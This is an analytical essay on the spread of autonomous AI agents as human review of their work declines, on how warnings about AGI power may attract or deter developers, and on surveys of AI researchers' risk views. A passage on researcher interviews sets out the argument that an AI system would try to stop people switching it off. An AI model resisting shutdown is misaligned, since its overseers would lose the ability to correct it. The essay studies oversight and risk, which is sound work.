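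The change did no obvious damage. Engineers reversed about the same share of code changes as before and did not seem to make more repairs afterwards. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If the human reviewers had mainly been preventing rare accidents, ten months at one company might be too short to show the effect of losing their reviews.

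Other projects show a similar tendency, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the period, colleagues reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The typical share for those with signs of AI was about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so that a few prolific people could not dominate the result. Among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the share reviewed fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of the people who now run many agents were working with little review before they had them.

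Other evidence points the other way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, but pull requests from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments. Projects may have accepted agents' work faster only because people gave agents smaller and better-defined jobs.

Review is one of several stages between writing code and having a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked all these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and estimated how much activity changed. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of coding AI: programs that complete lines of code, agents that work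 alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is done.

| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Sets of changes saved | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Versions released | 1.3 times |

They explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. How much the stage produces depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. The estimates fit an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. With equal weights for simplicity, a single stage then produces

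\[
Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}
\]

where *C* is the amount of code coming in and *H* the human effort at that stage, both compared with their level before AI. If 2.8 times as much code arrives and people put in the same effort as before, output rises by 24%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. But if the effort at that stage doubled as well, output would be almost 2.3 times its original level.

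A firm in this position gains almost nothing from a faster coding agent but a great deal from more review, by people or machines. Branwen's argument from Amdahl's law leads to the same conclusion. A company short of people will be tempted to use machines for the review. Human review had also become the constraint at Anthropic, where Claude wrote most of the code by 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

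A firm that released its code without human review would still have to attract customers. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number rose in most of the stores from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. The extra products may have been poor, or customers may need time to find them.

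### Plans for automated research

The AI companies are using agents in their own research. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

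eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human staff. People decided what needed doing, and several agents at a time did bounded pieces of it. The figure therefore measures how much work OpenAI hands over, and not how many researchers it could do without.

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, according to the company. The Next Web gives the share as 80%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts it higher. In either case, people could still have chosen every experiment the code was written for.

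Both companies say people will stay in charge. OpenAI describes its future researcher as working under human supervision. Anthropic has set out three scenarios and, according to The Decoder, sees itself in the one where AI does more and more of the work while people keep control of the direction. In the next scenario, AI systems improve themselves without people. These are statements of intent, and "supervision" could mean anything from approving each experiment to reading a monthly summary.

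Companies also limit autonomy in the products they sell. HubSpot, which makes business software, has its agents ask for approval by default, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before it completes a purchase. But HubSpot's customers can let agents start automatically and work without approval, and Claude Code's users can turn off its approval requests. Such defaults slow the loss of human approval but don't prevent it, because customers who want speed can change the setting.

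OpenAI's ambitions go further than its present system. In an interview for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of systems that could work indefinitely. The official aim of furthering progress in deep learning has no natural end either. The announcements are compatible with Drexler's approach, in which many systems each do one bounded job and people choose the next one, but also with giving a single system the overall aim and letting it choose the jobs.

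### How the predictions have done

Karnofsky was wrong about how tempting it would be to let a system that makes plans also carry them out. People did this with language models almost at once. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one participant credited him with foreseeing something like ChatGPT, which at first only answered questions, but thought that Branwen was winning because people were turning such models into agents as fast as they could. Karnofsky's prediction was strictly about AGI, so it may be too early for a final verdict. Still, it would be odd for developers to make their most capable system a tool after building agents from all the earlier ones.

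He was more accurate about how the change would happen. As he had suggested they might, developers and users have mostly stopped requiring approval one step at a time, starting with steps that seemed safe.

Branwen predicted most accurately whether people would build agents. He also gave the right reason, since human review became a bottleneck in software and firms responded by reviewing each change less. Reviewers also approve more and comment less, which parallels his account of chess, although nobody has shown that their reviews make the software worse. His claim that agents are worth more than tools has less support. More organisations have scaled chatbots than agents, and the survey found no increase in the share that earn anything from AI.

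Drexler was closer to right about whether anyone would build agents with broad and lasting goals. The agents in the Index mostly do bounded jobs, and customers pay for the results, as he expected. The Index requires an agent to pursue high-level objectives, with "make money" as an example, but a product can qualify by reliably using software three times in a row without step-by-step instructions.

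In 2019 he expected specialised systems, and he later acknowledged that he was wrong. Almost all of the thirty products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

A few systems come closer to lasting goals. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have features for setting goals and running on a schedule. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how a user can have an agent work continuously through a list of jobs and step in only when something fails. Suppose the accounting firm has its coding assistant find and repair failing tests every night. The assistant may run for years without having a lasting goal, because each repair ends when the test passes and nothing it does tonight serves a plan for next year. If the firm instead asked it to keep customers satisfied for as long as possible, it would have a reason to plan beyond a single night.

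Anthropic's data also include agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction. Profit is an open-ended goal, though trading is a single domain. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it gave no figures for how many customers wanted such agents.

People have built agents with very broad goals, beginning with AutoGPT, but there is little record of customers paying for them. Drexler would say that customers don't need them, but it could equally be that the early ones didn't work. Low sales of an agent that got stuck in loops reveal little about the demand for one that could run a business. AutoGPT's users gave it broad goals as soon as they could, which suggests that at least some people wanted such agents before the agents were capable enough. Sales of coding agents can't settle the question, because a firm that wants an agent to fix its code may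 not want one to decide its strategy.

McCluskey treated agency as a matter of degree and expected the burden of supervision to push people gradually towards more of it, which fits the software companies well. He also expected the temptation to be strongest among lone programmers and struggling startups, and the hobbyists who told AutoGPT to save or destroy the world support this. But he named OpenAI as an organisation that might be satisfied with the progress from services, and OpenAI now has the most openly stated plan for research systems that never have to stop. Whether that counts against him depends on who chooses the research questions. If OpenAI's staff still assign them one at a time, the automated researcher will be a very large collection of services. If the system chooses them itself for years in pursuit of faster progress, OpenAI will have built the kind of agent he thought it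 could do without.

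## How a warning could deter or attract builders

In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey advised safety researchers not to tempt developers by calling self-rewriting AI much more powerful, and not to play down its risks either. Nobody knew at the time whether self-rewriting would beat other ways of improving AI. When McCluskey considered whether Drexler's services would take longer to develop than self-improving AI, he answered "Maybe". Safety researchers could therefore follow his advice without hiding anything, because admitting the uncertainty was accurate and would tempt developers less. They would face a harder choice if experiments showed that self-rewriting systems were better, because an accurate warning would then also encourage developers to build them.

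McCluskey also saw a drawback to overly broad warnings. If safety researchers call ordinary AI research dangerous, the people who do that research have a motive to resist safety work. He thought Drexler's approach eased this conflict.

### Two messages in one warning

A power warning tells its listeners that a system would be dangerous and also that it would work. The messages are hard to separate, because a system too weak to run a company is also too weak to do much damage with one. Which message a listener acts on depends on what they believed beforehand and on what they stand to gain or lose. A builder who cares only about money will go ahead if

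\[
(1-r)\,B \;-\; r\,L \;-\; c \;>\; 0
\]

where *B* is what a working system would be worth to the builder, *r* the probability of a disaster, *L* the builder's own loss in a disaster and *c* the cost of the project.

Suppose an entrepreneur thinks an AGI agent would cost $120 million to build and earn him $100 million. He also sees a 1% chance of a disaster, in which he would earn nothing and lose a further $100 million. He expects to lose $22 million overall, so he doesn't build it. Then a warning convinces him that the agent could earn him $1 billion, but that the chance of disaster is 20% and the further loss would be $1 billion. He now expects to gain $480 million, so he wants to build the agent even though he thinks a disaster is twenty times as likely as before.

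A competitor who already expected to earn $1 billion, and saw a 1% chance of losing the same amount, learns only about the danger from the warning. Her expected gain falls from $860 million to $480 million, and she would give up if she thought the risk was above 44%. The same warning can therefore discourage people who already took the technology seriously while attracting others who never had.

A builder may lose little even in an enormous disaster. McCluskey expected concern about risk to deter large companies more easily than startups, and one reason to expect this is that a startup can lose no more than it owns. A builder who cares about everyone's losses will be easier to deter, unless they believe that others will build the system anyway and less carefully. They may then decide to build it first, as the founders of some AI laboratories did.

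The effect also depends on what the warning emphasises. The entrepreneur will be less tempted if he learns that he probably couldn't control the system, because he can't count on earning $1 billion from a machine that ignores his instructions. A warning that focuses on harm to the public doesn't change how much he expects to earn.

### Drawing attention to a possibility

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) names several ways true information can do harm. An "idea hazard" arises when a general idea is dangerous even without details, such as the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable developer can work out the details, and a demonstration that the bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. An "attention hazard" arises when people draw attention to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public.

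Anyone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from. If a country's experts spend their time discussing defences against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts identify their country's greatest weakness, the more their conclusions help the enemy.

AI developers usually mean no harm, but they too must choose among many lines of research. A careful argument that one design would outperform all others could shorten their search. This effect should be strongest for obscure ideas. In 2011 few people had thought seriously about AGI agents. By 2026 companies were advertising AI agents to the public, so developers would have learned little from another general warning about agents. They could still have learned something new from a warning that named a neglected training method.

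Bostrom also described how trying to conceal an idea can draw attention to it, because someone who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a memoir he called "rather dull", which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also noted that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A lurid warning might therefore keep respectable researchers away from AGI, but it could also keep them away from AGI safety.

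Bostrom was cataloguing these harms and did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. He wrote that one likes to believe that research into extreme risks reduces those risks on balance.

### When one optimist is enough

A warning can persuade nearly everyone and still fail if any single builder can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh them and releases the particles, lowering the temperature for everyone.

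In their model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

\[
P = 1-(1-p)^N
\]

In their example, the project's true value is −1, and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and in a large group that estimate will probably be too high.

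The formula can be used to compare a warning's two effects. Suppose that 20 organisations could build an AGI agent with broad and lasting goals, and that each independently has a 10% chance of building one. A warning then halves each organisation's chance to 5%, but it may also lead other organisations to consider building one.

| | Possible builders | Chance that each goes ahead | Chance that at least one does |
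|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| Warning reaches only the original group | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Warning doubles the group, roughly | 41 | 5% | 88% |
| Warning triples the group | 60 | 5% | 95% |

The break-even point is about 41 builders, because 0.95 to the power of 41 is almost the same as 0.9 to the power of 20. When each builder's chance of going ahead is small, multiplying it by the number of possible builders gives a good approximation. The expected number who go ahead is two without the warning, one if the warning only discourages people, and three if it also triples the group. A warning that halves willingness does more harm than good once it more than doubles the number of possible builders.

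These figures assume that the newcomers are as willing to go ahead as everyone else. If the 40 newcomers in the last row are mostly curious and each has only a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that somebody does is 76%, and the warning has still helped. But newcomers drawn by the power could be more willing than the original group.

The result also depends on whether the organisations decide independently. If they all followed the same expert's judgment, the chance that anyone went ahead would be 10% before the warning and 5% after it, whether there were 20 organisations or 60. Real developers read the same research and depend on many of the same investors, so their decisions are probably neither fully independent nor identical. A warning can also link their decisions. This helps if the warning leads to a law or a shared moratorium, such as the pause on recombinant DNA research that American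 microbiologists agreed on in 1974, but it does harm if all the developers conclude at once that a race has begun.

Newcomers matter less when the work is expensive. If only four of the original 20 organisations can afford it, halving their willingness lowers the chance from 34% to 19%, and 40 newcomers who can't afford it don't raise it again. The newcomers may still take jobs with those four or invest in them, which would speed up the work without adding another independent attempt. They could also become builders later if the cost falls.

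Publishing the warning can be a unilateral act too. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people sometimes disagree about whether to disclose information. They give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew its mechanism. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought that secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. If 20 people notice that an AI design would be dangerously powerful, the one most optimistic about the effects of speaking will decide for all of them whether the warning becomes public.

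Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer more to the group, for instance by taking a vote or imagining how one would turn out. They concede that this rule may not have served humanity well in the past, when dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress. But they add that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier societies discouraged dissent so strongly that a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. Scientists today may need that bias less, because they win prizes for being original and first. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on the concession about the past.

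### How builders respond to one another

The illustration treats each builder's willingness as fixed, but builders also react to their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

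A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When enmity is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team weighs a better chance of winning against a worse chance that its AI will work, and the model finds the point at which no team can gain by changing its own safety level. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, that level is

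\[
s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\mu}{e\,n}\right)
\]

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with μ, because a higher μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
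| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability makes these races more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the next team is close behind, which happens more often than all teams being weak. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

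This result is about what teams know of each other's progress, so it applies to a warning such as "our competitor is about to build an AGI agent", but not directly to the claim that an AGI agent would be powerful. That claim could raise enmity by convincing the teams that whoever wins will dominate the rest, and it could raise *n* by attracting new competitors. In the last column of the table, both changes together raise the chance of disaster from 23% to 67%.

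In the model, a warning cannot help by informing the teams of the danger, because they already know exactly how much risk they are taking. They take it because any team that slows down alone may lose. Real developers may underestimate the danger, in which case a warning could make them more careful, an effect the model cannot represent.

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability. If *k* is a country's capability minus its safety, country 1 beats country 2 with probability

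\[
P(1\ \text{wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}
\]

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. When *m* is low, luck plays a large part, so a country gains little by cutting corners. Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when leads were highly decisive. In one case with high enmity, it became more dangerous when *m* reached about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that rivals were far apart, and so had less reason to compete, outweighed the danger of discovering that they were close.

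Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Still, the missile episode is a clear example of an exaggerated claim of power that spurred a competitor, although Khrushchev meant it as a boast, not a warning.

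Other models also find that competition does not always lead to recklessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivalry is only moderate or the lagging country is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology before catching up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leading country shares other discoveries and the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. How much a warning about the power of agents adds to the danger therefore depends on how hostile the competitors already are and whether they can make such agreements.

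*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some indication of how people behave in a race when they know the risks. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

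Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of opponents and race position in advance, so other researchers need to repeat it. The players also risked only a private setback in a short game and knew the odds from the start. The experiment therefore can't show how people react when they learn of a danger they had overlooked. It does suggest that once a race is under way, telling competitors that the risk is even higher may achieve less than assuring them that their rivals are being careful.

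### Talking about a race

People can behave as if they were in a race without being in one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. These risks include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The paper looks for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. Chatham House (2023) adds that governments in a hurry might set aside ethical principles entirely, or adopt them only to get ahead.

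The argument for racing to build AI depends on the belief that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody "won" electricity in a lasting way. Thomas Edison became rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is like electricity, a country that gets it a year late loses little. A warning about AI's power tells people that AI is different, which makes racing seem reasonable. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

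Some people in American politics have repeated the claim that AI will be powerful without the warning that it will be dangerous. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Lawfare quotes lobbyists who cited the race in support of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. These companies and lobbyists had commercial and political reasons to talk about a race whether or not anybody had warned of AGI, so their statements are weak evidence that warnings led to such talk. They do show that someone who warns about AI's power can't control which part of the warning others repeat.

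### The case for speaking

If safety researchers kept quiet about the power of AGI agents, developers would still hear about it from people who wanted to sell such agents. Customers pay for software that finishes a job, and companies had built and advertised such software by 2026. Because the attraction is already widely known, a warning can add only a little to it, while silence would leave developers hearing much less about the danger. The argument for warning developers was weaker in 2011, when few firms were pursuing AGI and Tallinn found that AI developers were often unaware of the danger. Developers then could have learned about the potential rewards of AGI, as well as the risks, from a warning.

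Silence is also hard to maintain. If 20 people know of a dangerous possibility and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it in a given year, the secret has a 36% chance of lasting the year. The first to speak may be the person most excited by the possibility, and developers would then hear about the power before the danger.

A legislature that requires companies to keep a person in the loop, or makes them pay for accidents, has to explain why to the companies and to voters. If nobody is willing to say that AGI agents could cause a catastrophe, a law against them will look arbitrary. Such laws could change the behaviour of builders whom no argument would persuade, and could keep careful firms from losing business to careless ones. In the race model, they would raise every team's safety together.

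McCluskey's advice is compatible with this. A safety researcher can explain why a self-rewriting system would be hard to test, and why its owner might lose control of it, without claiming that it would outperform everything else. This is harder with legislators, who are the most able to stop builders but may not act on a danger unless they believe the technology will be powerful enough to cause it. Persuading them may therefore require making the same claim that attracts builders.

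### What each view predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about what happened after prominent warnings.

| | If warnings mainly attract builders | If warnings mainly deter them | If profit decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Newcomers name a warning as their reason for joining | Researchers who know the arguments avoid or leave the riskiest work | Researchers go where pay and resources are best |
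| New projects | More projects begin after a warning, even without a technical advance | Fewer begin, or their founders limit the goals of their systems | Projects follow successful products and falling costs |
| Existing companies | Companies speed up and cite the size of the prize | Companies delay or restrict systems at some cost to themselves | Companies change course only for customers, accidents or laws |

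A rise in investment after a warning would not prove that the warning caused it, because people tend to issue warnings when AI has just improved, and the improvement attracts investors too. Collections of anecdotes will also overrepresent people whom warnings attracted. A founder who read about the power of AGI and started a company will be asked about it in interviews, while someone who read the same book and decided against starting one usually leaves no record.

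An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers who had not yet chosen a project would each read a randomly assigned text. One text would describe only what an AGI agent could do, a second would add the dangers, and a third would explain the dangers while stressing that nobody knows whether such a system would be better than the alternatives. A control group would read about an unrelated topic. The experimenter would then record what the participants chose to work on over the next year, as well as how worried they said they were.

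## Surveys and interviews on how AI researchers respond to risk arguments

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave machine-learning researchers eight short texts and talks about advanced AI and its dangers. They picked participants at random from researchers with papers at three leading conferences in 2021, and about 28 took part. Each participant rated all eight pieces from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

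Participants most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, about how AI changes in kind as it grows. A talk by Joseph Carlsmith, based on his report about power-seeking AI, came last, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why deep learning could produce systems with the wrong goals did only a little better. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

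Carlsmith's talk was probably the closest of the eight to a warning about AI's power, so its low rating is weak evidence against the idea that such warnings excite researchers in general. The rating doesn't rule out that they excite a few researchers. A text that put off 27 of the 28 participants would have scored badly even if it inspired the other one to start a company.

The ratings also measure appeal rather than persuasion. In the online discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader pointed out that an article unrelated to risk could have come first. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention the subject. Another reader guessed that most researchers would finish those posts and continue their careers as before, whereas Gates's own talk, which came second, would at least teach them the basic arguments about catastrophe. Gates and Burns had no data on this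 because they had not asked researchers how much each piece changed their minds.

Some of the differences were also small. On average, participants rated how much they liked Steinhardt's posts at 5.7 and Gates's talk at 5.4. A reader calculated that if the true averages were equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 29% of the time. That calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, so a test that compared each person's two ratings might be more sensitive. Everyone also received the pieces in the same order, and coming straight after Steinhardt's posts may have affected the score for Carlsmith's talk.

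### Arguing with researchers in person

Gates had already put some of the same arguments to researchers directly, in interviews with 97 of them in February and March 2022. Nearly all were selected through two large conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes 40- to 60-minute Zoom conversations with people who had answered an unsolicited email and were paid for their time.

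One argument concerned the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intended. Another, about instrumental incentives, was that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Researchers who rejected these arguments often said that developers would test a system before releasing it, or would not give it an objective that caused such behaviour. Some expected people or other AI systems to oversee it. The last two objections resemble Karnofsky's safeguard, and human review has since declined at some software companies.

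Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, and 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a large share for a single conversation, but the interviewees were reporting to the person who had argued with them, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had spent an hour discussing something else. The answer also doesn't show which way their beliefs changed. A researcher who came away thinking that AGI was closer than expected, and therefore more exciting to work on, could truthfully have said yes.

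### Who gives the warning

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in 2017 that safety advocates had paid too little attention to the social psychology of AI researchers. Rules and incentives can push researchers towards safer designs against their wishes, but criticism from outsiders may only make them more resistant. Baum thought that appealing to norms researchers already held might lead them to want safer designs themselves.

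The ratings that Gates and Burns collected fit this argument fairly well. Participants tended to prefer pieces written by machine-learning researchers for other machine-learning researchers. Gates was not an AI researcher, but Gates's talk, which came second, reported what other AI researchers thought, so it too relied on opinions from the participants' own field. But the popular and less popular pieces differed in content as well as authorship, and either could explain the scores.

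One reader suggested separating the two by keeping the texts and swapping the authors' names. An experimenter could go further and write four versions of one warning, two under the name of a prominent machine-learning researcher and two under that of a philosopher. In each pair, one version would appeal to a norm that engineers already accept, such as testing a product before selling it, and the other would argue from the risk of extinction. Participants would state their views before and after reading. If people became less willing to support safety measures after reading the philosopher's versions, that would be evidence of the hardening that Baum described. Low ratings can't show it, since a reader may dislike a text without changing their mind.

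AI researchers have norms about what their colleagues should build. In a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, respondents overwhelmingly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics. Such a norm would be harder to apply to agents with broad goals, because a researcher who trains a model may not know whether customers will give it a bounded task or an open-ended one.

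Another survey, from 2025, found that its 111 AI experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the general form of the argument about switching a system off. The least concerned experts also knew the least about such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments made people worry, or because people who were already worried had more reason to read about them.

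### How worried researchers are

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its staff write to researchers who have published at leading AI venues and ask them to predict AI's progress and consequences, including when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents for each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the surveys, gives the year by which respondents put the chance of this happening at 50%.

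| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, so new wording doesn't explain the twelve-year drop in the forecast from 2022. But wording does matter a great deal within a survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for when they would be able to take over every task.

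AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question in 2023, with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the average 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when relatively few of them change their answers.

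Researchers disagree widely about this risk. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the estimates in a December 2024 survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, because both are unacceptably high chances of extinction. The difference may matter more to an individual choosing a project, since someone who puts the risk at 1% can easily believe that the benefits outweigh it.

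Extinction was also not the main concern for most of them. In the 2024 survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% had that level of concern about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the item closest to an AGI agent. Portfolio compares these results with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. People may take a risk seriously when asked about it but rarely think of it otherwise. If so, a warning about the power of AI agents would mostly remind these researchers of something they had already accepted and put aside.

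AI Impacts also asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Faster development and slower development each got 34%, and 29% preferred the current pace. The share who wanted development to be much slower rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it. Worry about AI therefore seems to make researchers want safety work alongside development more often than less development. That preference would suit a company that hires safety researchers while it builds AGI agents.

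AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, almost 40% thought that development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favour slowing or stopping development. The higher figure includes people who want development to stop, so both figures may come from the same poll.

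In the Cybernews poll, about 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a recursively self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only about 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, compared with 29% who expected it to be bad. Evidently some researchers regard self-improving AI as a serious danger and still expect a good outcome. They could accept a warning about the power of such systems and continue their work, because their views give them a reason to take care but no obvious reason to stop.

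AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen, so the two polls don't show that support for slowing down rose from 34% to 40%. Even a random sample of 103 people would also have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

### Who answers and who is missing

For its fourth survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a given difference in response rates. Let *x* be the true share of researchers who hold some view and *k* how many times more likely they are to reply than the rest. The share among respondents is then

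\[
s = \frac{kx}{kx + (1-x)}
\]

Across versions of the question about extinction or loss of power, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to reply, they would make up only 34% of the field; if they were half as likely, about 68%. The survey's main conclusion, that a substantial part of the field sees a serious risk, holds in either case, but the actual share could be well above or below half.

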